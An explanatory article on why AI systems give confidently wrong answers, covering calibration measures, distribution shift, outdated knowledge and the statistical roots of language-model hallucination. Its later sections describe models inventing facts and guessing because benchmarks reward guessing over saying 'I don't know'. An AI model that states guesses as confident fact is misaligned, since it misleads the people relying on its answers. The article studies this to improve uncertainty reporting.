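# Confidently wrong AI outputs, and adding a confidence output so that a system can flag when it does not know

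## What does it mean for an AI system to be confidently wrong?

An AI system is confidently wrong when it gives an incorrect answer with the same assurance, or the same high probability, as its correct ones. A chatbot's mistaken sentence reads as smoothly as an accurate one, and an image classifier, which assigns each photograph one of a fixed set of labels, outputs a label whether it is right or wrong. One proposed remedy is a confidence output, a number produced alongside the answer that estimates the probability that the answer is correct or, for a system that acts in an environment, the reward it will get. If that number dropped whenever the system had poor grounds for its answer, the system could say "I don't know", or stop and call a person.

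People already use such answers to make practical decisions. Just before the November 2026 US midterm elections, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong while millions of Americans turned to them for election information. Users do not reliably doubt the answers themselves. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) described a study in which access to AI advice cut people's "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%, while their accuracy fell from 27% to 9%.

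### Training, and what can change after it

Developers train most AI systems with supervised learning, reinforcement learning, or both. In supervised learning, they supply inputs with correct outputs, such as photographs labelled with what they show, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers to make its outputs match the supplied ones as closely as possible on average. In reinforcement learning, the system produces an answer or an action and receives a reward, and the algorithm makes the answers or actions that received more reward more likely. The reward can be as simple as 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for anything else.

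Developers want low error on future inputs, but they can only measure error on the examples they have. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) link the two with the usual assumption that every example, old or new, comes independently from one fixed probability distribution. If that holds, performance on enough fresh examples is a fair guide to performance in use.

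Distribution shift is a difference between the data or environment a system was trained on and those it encounters in use. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that was trained on San Francisco's roads and then has to drive through a Boston winter. The car has probably never encountered snow. Researchers call inputs unlike the training data out-of-distribution. Sometimes only the proportions change, as when a disease that was rare in the training hospital is common in the hospital where the system is used.

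The right answer can also change while the input stays the same. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters put the same news questions to four AI assistants. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public radio, reported that when asked who the Pope was, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each answered "Francis" to at least one broadcaster, although Francis had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. The wording of the question is familiar, so an alarm that reacts only to unfamiliar inputs would not have gone off.

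### The answer and the confidence in it

An image classifier computes a score for each label, and a final step called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The label with the largest number is the answer. Engineers often read that number, the maximum softmax probability, as the system's confidence. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two test photographs that EfficientNet, a well-known classifier, mislabelled, one as "typewriter keyboard" at 83% and the other as "stone wall" at 88%. A high probability need not reflect good evidence for a label, because the probabilities must sum to one whatever the image shows. In an example from Rudner and Toner, a program that reads handwritten zip codes must divide a total of one among the ten digits even when the image shows a squashed bug.

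The confidence of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can be measured in several ways, and the results disagree. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) compared four measures across 23 model variants, using multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The first was the probability the model gave to its chosen option letter, and the second was the share of ten repeated runs that produced the same option. For the other two, the researchers prompted the models to write a percentage and, separately, to hedge with words such as "probably", which they converted to numbers using native speakers' judgements. The option-letter probabilities matched actual accuracy best and the written percentages worst. Some of the confidences that the models put into words were below 25% on questions with four options, which makes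 little sense for the option a model prefers. On open-ended questions, hedging words performed better than the probabilities.

The meaning of a confidence number also depends on when the system produces it. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) separates confidence given before a model starts reasoning, which estimates whether it will solve the problem, from confidence given afterwards, which estimates whether the answer it has just written is right. The two estimates can differ without either being wrong.

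### Calibration and discrimination

A good confidence output needs two properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often the system is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Rudner and Toner give the example of a system that scans retinas for disease. If the system is calibrated, half of the eyes it scores at 50% are diseased, and a doctor can treat a patient scored at 30% differently from one scored at 0.1%, even though neither is likely to have the disease. Discrimination is the degree to which right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, regardless of the exact values.

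A system's confidence scores can separate right answers from wrong ones without being well calibrated, and vice versa. A model that gives 0.9 whenever it is right and 0.8 whenever it is wrong separates the two perfectly, but it is poorly calibrated because all of its 0.8 answers are wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives 0.6 on every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't flag errors because they are the same for right and wrong answers.

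Researchers quantify these properties with three common measures, illustrated here with ten invented answers. The system gives five answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other five a confidence of 0.6. The last column shows the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

| Answer | Confidence | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
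| 1 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.9 | wrong | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.6 | right | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.6 | right | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.6 | wrong | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.6 | wrong | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.6 | wrong | 0.36 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the answers. At 0.9 confidence, the system got four of five answers right, so its accuracy was 0.8 and the gap was 0.1. At 0.6, it got two of five right, so its accuracy was 0.4 and the gap was 0.2. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

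The Brier score is the average of the last column, 2.25 / 10 = 0.225, and lower is better. The one confident error, answer 5, contributes more than a third of the total.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, and the other 10 are ties. The AUROC is therefore (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71, compared with a chance level of 0.5.

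If the ten answers stay the same and only the confidences change, the three measures disagree about which system is best:

| Confidence on the same ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on five, 0.6 on five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 on every answer | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 when right, 0.8 when wrong | 0.38 | 0.262 | 1.00 |

The system that always reports 0.6 has the best ECE, but its confidence is useless because it is the same for right and wrong answers, and no relabelling can change that. The system in the bottom row scores worst on two of the three measures but is the easiest to repair, since anyone who spots the pattern can read 0.9 as "right" and 0.8 as "wrong".

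The same trick works on any classifier. One replaces the top probability on every input with the classifier's overall accuracy, a modification that *JUCAL* (2026) calls "absurd". The answers stay the same and ECE falls to zero, but the confidence scores no longer distinguish one case from another. The Brier score is harder to game because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. Some developers use it as a training reward for that reason.

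ECE has other weaknesses. It does not show the direction of the error, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) notes, so an ECE of 0.15 could come from overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture. It also depends on how the answers are grouped. Merging the 0.8 and 0.9 answers from the bottom row into one group lowers the ECE from 0.38 to 0.26. Finally, a low overall ECE can hide poor calibration on some kinds of request. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports a model with an ECE of 0.045 on Portuguese-language requests overall and 0.312 on those about dates and times, so the overall figure would be a poor guide for someone using that model to manage a calendar.

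In real systems, too, one of the two properties can improve without the other. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on factual questions, rewarding only correct answers, and it reached 63% accuracy. They then asked it for a percentage confidence in each answer. Those percentages had an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same scores it would get by writing "100%" every time. For the same answers, using the probability of the answer's own words as the confidence raised the AUROC to 0.72 but left the ECE at 0.36. A probe, here a simple formula fitted to the model's internal activity, cut the ECE to 0.10, but its AUROC was only 0.55. Its Brier score of 0.24 was about what a constant 63% would score.

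### What a shift does to the numbers

A classifier that gives 90% confidence on every photograph and gets 90 in 100 right has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. If it gets only 60 in 100 right in a new setting but still gives 90% confidence, its ECE rises to 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.30.

The Brier score rises from 0.09 to 0.33, and it is possible to say where the rise comes from. For a group of answers with confidence *q* and accuracy *p*, the average squared difference equals *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². In the new setting the first term is 0.24, which is the price of a harder task. The second is 0.09, and this is the part due to confidence staying put. Had the confidence dropped to 60%, the classifier would have made the same 40 errors in 100, but its users would have known to expect them. (They still would not have known which 40.)

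The operator sees no change, because every output shows 90% confidence both before and after the move. To discover the 0.30, someone has to find out the correct labels for a sample of the new photographs.

When a classifier meets unfamiliar inputs, its confidence can fall much less than its accuracy. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained classifiers to sort photographs into 25 broad categories, such as dog and fungus, then tested them on kinds of dog and fungus that were absent from training. The right answer was still "dog" or "fungus". For ResNet-50, a standard image network, accuracy fell from 91.0% to 60.7%, while average confidence fell about a third as much, from 93.4% to 82.3%. The expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 2.5 to 21.7 percentage points.

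How far confidence fell also depended on the type of shift. When the researchers damaged familiar photographs enough to cause the same drop in accuracy as the unfamiliar kinds, confidence fell by 18.6 points instead of about 11. Discrimination also got worse for the unfamiliar kinds, with AUROC dropping by 0.15 to 0.18 on this set and two of the other three. This loss is harder to fix, because rescaling the confidences can bring their average back into line with accuracy but doesn't change their order.

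### Ignorance and chance

A confidence of 50% can reflect two different kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both. Uncertainty about the coin flip is called aleatoric, because it comes from chance in the world and no further information would reduce it. Uncertainty that more knowledge would remove is called epistemic, as with "kichwa", which a dictionary would show means head.

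A "does not know" flag should catch epistemic uncertainty. When a system gives 50% for a coin flip, more knowledge wouldn't improve the estimate, and calling in a person would waste that person's time. A confidence output that gives only the probability of being correct doesn't separate this kind of randomness from epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that this may do no harm if the system has to answer regardless. The distinction starts to matter once the system can decline, wait or look something up. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) draws a related line between uncertainty that comes from the question, which calls for a clarifying question, and uncertainty that comes from the model, which calls for a tool such as a search engine. It reports that even leading models struggled to tell the two apart.

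Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes, but under distribution shift, whether more data helps depends on where it comes from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small example. A hidden coin flip permanently fixes the correct label in a new setting, while labels in the training setting are random and unrelated to that flip. After a billion training examples, a learner would still be at 50/50 about the new setting, but one example from the new setting would reveal the correct label. The learner's uncertainty is due to ignorance rather than chance, even though more training data does not reduce it.

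A confidence output can also score well without tracking what the system knows, just by being lower on hard questions. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by comparing saved copies of one model from different stages of its training, keeping only the questions that one copy got right and another got wrong. Each question is equally obscure for both copies, so a confidence score based on obscurity alone cannot distinguish the copy that is right from the one that is wrong. The paper measures confidence by output consistency, which is how concentrated a model's answers are on one option, right or wrong. For Marin 8B, on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy*, the AUROC of this measure was 0.886 over the full set and 0.760 on the selected questions. The second figure is well above chance, but part of the first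 came from recognising hard questions rather than from gaps in that copy's own knowledge.

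## Why does a trained system stay confident after its environment changes?

Training fits a system's confidence to the examples its developers had, and does little to control that confidence anywhere else. Several mechanisms then tend to keep it high. (Some confident errors need no change of environment, as when a language model guesses because the usual grading rewards guessing.)

### Training corrects confidence only on the training examples

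An image classifier usually learns by minimising cross-entropy loss. For each training photograph, the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Confident mistakes therefore produce large losses, and training strongly corrects them.

The loss is computed only on the training photographs. Suppose two classifiers give identical outputs on all of them, but on a photograph of a snow-covered road one gives 30% confidence and the other 99%. They have the same loss, so training does not favor the less confident one. Training even pushes somewhat toward higher confidence. Once a classifier labels every training photograph correctly, it can still cut its loss about tenfold by going from 99% to 99.9% confidence on each, and the larger scores that achieve this can carry over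 to other inputs.

Rudner and Toner explain that an obvious fix, adding a "none of the above" label, is hard because the label would need training examples, and developers don't have data that represents everything a system might come across.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, tested whether training a classifier to be unsure about one kind of unfamiliar input also lowers its confidence on another. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as cat and truck, and then gave it pictures of house numbers. None of the ten labels was right, yet its average confidence was 80%. They then trained a second classifier with random noise as half of each batch and penalised confidence on the noise. Average confidence fell from 82.5% to 10% on noise, the lowest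 possible with ten labels, and to 33% on house numbers. The error rate on ordinary test photographs stayed at 8.9%.

The penalty made no real difference on CIFAR-100, a set of similar-looking photographs of other things, where confidence stayed at 76%. A deployed classifier is more likely to receive photographs like these than pure noise.

### Softmax and distance from the training data

Softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between the labels' scores. With two labels whose scores are *a* and *b*, the confidence in the first is

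e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)).

If a classifier gives two labels scores of 2 and 0, softmax converts them to 88% confidence in the first label. Scores of −20 and −22 also produce 88%, even if both are far lower than any score the classifier produced in training. A low score for every label might have been a warning, but softmax uses only the difference between the scores.

In many networks, the gap also grows with distance from the data. A ReLU network alternates between weighted sums and the ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each label's score is therefore a function made of flat pieces, and within each piece the score changes at a constant rate as the input moves in a straight line.

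Multiplying all of an input's numbers by a growing factor α moves the input outward along a straight line. Each piece is convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't re-enter it. There are finitely many pieces, so past some point the line stays inside a single piece. There, each label's score equals α times a slope, plus a constant. The score with the largest slope exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit, so the softmax probability of its label approaches 100%.

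If the constants are zero and the original scores are 2 and 0, doubling the input gives scores of 4 and 0, and so 98.2% confidence. Multiplying the original input by five gives scores of 10 and 0, and so 99.995% confidence, even though scaling the input adds no evidence.

Hein and colleagues proved that this happens for almost every starting input, as long as no two labels have the same slopes within a piece, which they consider a very weak condition. They also showed that a common correction called temperature scaling does not prevent it. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, chosen to fit held-out data. Dividing the scores by five would bring the example back to 88%, but multiplying the original input by 25 instead of five would restore the 99.995%.

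The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values have a maximum. To test how much this matters, the researchers took random noise images and scaled each one until the classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor ranged from 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits to 28 for one trained on house numbers. They then forced the pixels back into the valid range, and each of the four classifiers still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images. Scaling can therefore produce high confidence even on images with valid pixel values, although the proof does not guarantee it.

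Some classifiers do not stay confident far from their training data. An older design, the radial basis function network, computes its scores from the distance between an input and stored training examples. Far from all of them, every score approaches zero, so softmax gives all labels nearly equal probability. The theorem does not cover transformers, the networks behind most language models, because their attention and normalisation steps are not piecewise linear. It also explains less about mild shifts, such as a new camera, than about extreme ones.

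### Features that merely accompanied the right answer

A classifier can also stay confident because it still finds the feature it relies on, even though that feature no longer predicts the label. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The share of X-rays with a pneumonia label was 34.2% at Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at Indiana University's network.

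The researchers trained a network on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH. Its AUROC, which measures how well it scored X-rays with pneumonia above those without, was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

Much of the pneumonia detector's AUROC of 0.931 came from recognising the hospital. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by where they were treated reached 0.861. Another network, trained to identify the hospital system from the image, was right on more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the two training systems. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image, though most regions of the image were enough by themselves. Within a single hospital system, where recognising the system doesn't help, the detector's AUROC was only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) or 0.733 (NIH).

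To check that the difference in disease rates was responsible, the team built training sets that differed only in those rates. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both Mount Sinai and NIH, AUROC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those two systems, the test a developer would normally run, and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, AUROC rose to 0.899 on new X-rays from the two systems but fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana.

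The predicted probabilities were also poorly calibrated at new hospitals. On a plot of actual against predicted risk, a well-calibrated network has a slope of 1. Networks trained at one hospital system and used at another had slopes as low as 0.047 and as high as 10.4. At a slope of 0.047, large differences in predicted risk corresponded to almost no difference in actual disease rates.

AUROC dropped significantly at an outside hospital in only three of five comparisons, and Indiana's figures are imprecise because it had only 39 pneumonia cases. Still, these shortcuts are hard to spot in advance. Mount Sinai's emergency department and inpatient wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two apart perfectly. The researchers noticed the difference only when they went through the images by hand.

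Zech and colleagues also describe a worse possibility. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs show the chest tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. A network could learn to look for the tube, and in an emergency department it would miss collapsed lungs in patients who have not been treated yet. Reinforcement-learning agents can also learn shortcuts. In the video game CoinRun, an agent learns to run to the right-hand wall, where the coin always was in training.

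### When the training data leaves the answer open

In the X-ray example, the image contained the evidence for the right answer, and better training data could have favoured that answer. In other cases, the training data does not determine a right answer. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on a worktop that held only mugs and ingredients. In use, it finds a vase in the way. Everything in the robot's training is compatible with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral.

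The robot's network will still output an action, and an estimated reward if it has an output for that. Both depend on how the network generalizes beyond its training data, which can vary with its architecture and its random starting weights. Two robots trained on identical data could treat the vase differently, each with high confidence.

Plaut accepts that adding vases to the training would fix this example, but argues that no developer can cover every situation in a sufficiently general environment, and that some situations do not exist yet when training takes place. A robot built on a language model might correctly guess that people prefer vases whole, because it would have plenty of text about vases to draw on. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, since the robot could not learn from internet text whether this particular owner was about to throw this vase out.

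Plaut concludes that such a robot needs a way to recognise the ambiguity and ask. Maximum softmax probability is a poor way to recognise it if training has made that probability high for one arbitrary reading of the situation.

### Changed inputs and changed answers

A shift can change the inputs, the relation between inputs and correct answers, or both. In covariate shift, the distribution *p*(*x*) of inputs *x* changes, but the distribution *p*(*y* | *x*) of correct answers *y* for a given input stays the same. For example, snow changes how a road looks, but a pedestrian on it should still be labeled a pedestrian. A change in *p*(*y* | *x*) is often called concept shift, and it means that the same input now has a different correct answer.

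Real shifts often change both the inputs and how they are labelled. Mount Sinai's X-rays came from different machines and sicker patients than Indiana's. Software also labelled a Mount Sinai X-ray positive when the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two hospital systems. The same image could therefore count as pneumonia at Mount Sinai but not at Indiana.

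A detector of unfamiliar inputs may catch covariate shift, which changes the inputs, but concept shift can change the correct answer while the input stays the same. A trained network with fixed parameters computes the same output whenever it gets the same input, so a chatbot asked who the Pope is gives the same probabilities the day before and the day after a new one takes office, though its confidence is justified only on the first day.

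### Facts that change after the training cutoff

For language models, the most common cause of concept shift is probably the passage of time. A model's training data ends at a cutoff date, and facts keep changing after it. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence reveals when its knowledge is out of date. The study used 3,511 questions about who led governments, coached teams, chaired organisations and owned companies, based on dated records from Wikidata, a public database. It tested six models of up to 9 billion parameters, with cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024. When asked who governed Pennsylvania in 2024, one model with a 2022 cutoff named Tom Wolf, whom Josh Shapiro had replaced in 2023.

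Measures of uncertainty taken from the models' outputs did about as well as chance at separating facts that had changed since the cutoff from facts that had not, with average AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.54. Probes designed to read correctness or uncertainty from the models' internal activity did little better, at 0.53 to 0.56. For 31% of the outdated answers naming someone who had left before the cutoff, the model's uncertainty was lower than for its median correct answer.

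A probe trained to recognise changed facts did much better, with AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.93 on facts it had not seen. This is consistent with the argument about fixed networks, because a model has no record of events after its data ended, so the probe is presumably estimating how likely a fact is to have changed. A simple formula can do part of this. If an office changes hands ρ times a year, the chance of at least one change within *t* years is roughly 1 − e^−ρ*t*. For an office that turns over every four years, the chance is 39% two years after the cutoff. On facts with a history of changes, this formula reached an AUROC of 0.71 and the probe reached 0.905, so the models' internal activity contains useful information beyond how often the office changes hands.

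Elbadry and colleagues also compared models with different cutoffs on identical questions. When an office had changed hands between two cutoffs, the older model nearly always got the higher warning score. Each model had its own probe, trained on labels for its own cutoff, so part of the gap may come from the probes. In a simulation where only 20% of the answers could be looked up, the probe caught 63% of the outdated ones, compared with 49% for the simple formula and 45% for the model's uncertainty about its first word. A warning for outdated knowledge is therefore possible, but developers have to build it for that purpose, and this work does not show that it carries over to much larger models.

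Models do better when the question itself concerns something new. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, such as when an actor died, and told them to write "I don't know" instead of speculating. For events after the last drop in a model's knowledge, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95%, but Gemma 3 27B declined only 46%, GPT-OSS-120B 32% and the small Gemma 3 4B 13%.

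These refusals don't come only from a model detecting gaps in its knowledge. Some developers train models to decline questions about anything after a stated date, and Claude Sonnet 4 also declined 29% of questions about the period on which its answers were best. Models can also be badly wrong about their own cutoff date. Grok-4 gave its cutoff as November 2023, but it answered questions well about events until late 2024.

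Inviting a model to say "I don't know" also helps less when the user does not realise that the answer depends on the date. In one of the team's tests, Llama 3.1 70B was asked whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. It relied on outdated American thresholds and expressed no doubt, although the EU had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024.

Old knowledge can also persist after training data includes its replacement. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) scored models on 512 medical questions whose accepted answer had changed, once against the old answers and once against the new. Llama 3.3 scored only 7.4 points higher against the new answers, and OLMo only 2.9. Across the full set of about 16,500 questions, average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before it, although these models' training data extended well past 2016. This may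 be partly because older findings have had longer to accumulate in textbooks and articles.

The cutoff also distorts the tests that developers use. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) had models forecast events from before their cutoffs as if they did not know the outcomes, and compared these forecasts with forecasts of later events. GPT-5.1's Brier score worsened by about 0.13 at its September 2024 cutoff, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at its January 2025 cutoff. The models' average score went from 0.11 to 0.24, close to the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every event a 50% chance. Human forecasters scored 0.232 and 0.243 on the same two groups of questions, so the later questions were only slightly harder. A developer who tested only on the earlier questions would have underestimated the later error by more than half.

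Answer keys go out of date as well. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive questions in the benchmarks it examined had outdated answers by July 2025. On those questions, a model that confidently gives the current answer is scored as confidently wrong.

### How calibration falls as the shift grows

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran an early large-scale test of confidence under increasing shift. They tested classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, using images distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. The labels remained correct after distortion. They compared seven ways of computing confidence, including plain softmax, temperature scaling, and ensembles, which here averaged the outputs of ten separately trained networks.

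Accuracy and calibration both got worse as distortion increased, for every method. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-10. Each column gives the ECE that the stated share of the 80 distorted test sets stayed below.

| Method | A quarter of test sets | Half | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
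| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling had the lowest error of the three at the easy end but lost its lead at the hard end. This is expected of a correction fitted to familiar data, because the right amount of correction changes with the shift. On online advertising data, where the researchers simulated shift by replacing some of the categories with random ones, temperature scaling made calibration worse, with a median ECE of 0.113 compared with 0.097 without it.

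Ensembles held up best on most measures, probably because separately trained networks agree where the training data constrained them and often disagree elsewhere. They were still far from reliable. In a test with DNA sequences, the researchers trained classifiers on ten classes of bacteria and then added sequences from 60 other classes to the test data. Even the best method was right less than 65% of the time on answers given with at least 90% confidence.

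### Newer image models do better

Ovadia and colleagues varied the method and used one network design per dataset. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) varied the network design instead, comparing 180 image models from 16 families. Calibration again tended to worsen as distortion increased, but it worsened more slowly for two newer designs, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer. Neither uses convolution, the sliding-filter operation central to earlier image networks.

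On familiar images, larger models within a family tended to be slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones, but under distortion, the larger models in most families were better calibrated. The most accurate models on shifted images were also generally the best calibrated, so improving accuracy may improve calibration too.

More training data does not seem to explain the improvement. When the team increased one model's initial training set from 1.3 million to 300 million images, its calibration error on ordinary photographs after temperature scaling was 0.0185 at both sizes. They suspect that the architecture matters most, but they did not establish why.

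These results weaken any claim that modern networks inevitably become wildly overconfident once the data shifts. Minderer and colleagues say that for some recent families, the loss of accuracy is probably the bigger practical concern. However, some calibration results depend on the measure used. When the team changed the number of groups used to compute ECE, the more accurate models in one family went from looking better calibrated to looking worse, although the Brier score, which needs no groups, supported the main comparison between families. The results also may not hold for other types of shift. The evidence on increasing severity comes from artificial distortions such as blur, and in Su and colleagues' tests, confidence reacted less to unfamiliar kinds of object than to such distortions.

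## Why do language models answer when they do not know, and how often do they?

Language models also give confident wrong answers when nothing has changed since training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

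Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version of the argument in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The first part of the argument is about pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of an enormous body of text. The second part is about the tests that developers use afterwards to decide which model is better.

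### Facts that appear only once

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a piece of text in the way that is most probable given its training text. Such a model rarely misspells words, because the same spellings recur throughout the training text. But birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work out a person's date of birth if the training text never gives it.

To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues compare writing statements with judging them. Take all the plausible statements of some kind and divide them into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. Now make a quiz in which half the statements come from the training text (which the proof assumes to be free of errors) and half are errors picked at random. Any base model can take this quiz. If it gives a statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, that counts as judging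 it valid, and anything lower counts as judging it false. The theorem is

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the quiz) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures one way the model's probabilities can differ from the frequencies in the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero.

Suppose a model has no information about some people's birthdays and gives every date the same probability for each person. Each statement then gets a probability slightly below 1/|*E*|, so the model classifies them all as false and gets the true half of the quiz wrong. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so by the formula its error rate when writing answers is at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

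An estimator from Alan Turing can be used to estimate how often a base model will be asked for a fact missing from its training text, based on the facts that appear there only once. Suppose the text contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, 200 of which concern people whose birthday comes up only once. If someone collected one more mention from the same sources, the chance that it would concern a person not yet in the collection is about 200/1,000, or 20%. If a base model is asked about people in the same proportions as its sources mention them, about 20% of the questions will therefore concern a birthday missing from its training text, and nearly every date it gives in response to those will be wrong.

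The full theorem subtracts correction terms, which matter when there is little data. With a singleton rate (the share of facts that appear exactly once) of 20% and well-matched probabilities, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% after a million training examples and about 18% after a hundred million. The bound is close to the best possible, since the paper describes a procedure whose error rate is only slightly above it.

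Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave an earlier form of this result, which did not cover questions or training text that contains "I don't know". The newer proof shows that adding many "I don't know" sentences to the training text does not solve the problem. A base model learns to write "I don't know" about as often as its sources did for that sort of question. Those sentences record what their writers didn't know, so they don't indicate what is missing from the model's own training.

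"Calibrated" in that title means that the model's probabilities for pieces of text match how common those pieces are. A model that always declined to name an unseen birthday would not be calibrated in this sense, because people who write about birthdays usually give the date. This kind of calibration does not conflict with honest confidence in an answer. In the example above, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is the right level of confidence given the available information. But when it has to write an answer, it picks one date, and the sentence reads the same as it would if the probability were 99%.

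Kalai and colleagues also argue that hallucination is not inevitable, contrary to a common claim. A question-and-answer database with a calculator attached, which outputs "I don't know" for everything else, would never hallucinate, although it would imitate text poorly.

One-off facts explain only some errors. Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, even though the titles of books and articles are repeated on web pages, in CVs and in other people's references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network is a worse store for titles than a database would be. Models can also fail at counting letters. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 instead of 1 in each of ten trials. The model receives text in chunks such as "EEP" rather than as letters, which makes counting hard. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons at length before answering,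 spelled the word out and got it right.

### Exams that reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train the base model further, partly to make it follow instructions and stop making things up. This has made hallucinations rarer. The second part of the argument is about why they persist.

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and declining earns zero, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. For example, a model that guesses a person's birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

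These fractions add up. Say a test has 100 questions, and two models both know the answers to 60 of them. On the other 40, each can narrow the answer down to four equally likely options. One model declines all 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets ten right and thirty wrong, and scores 70. Anyone who picks a model by its score will pick the one that made thirty false statements over the one that made none. (Deducting points for wrong answers can reverse the ranking.)

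Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and programming, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and its grading instructions suggest that admitting ignorance might still score below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

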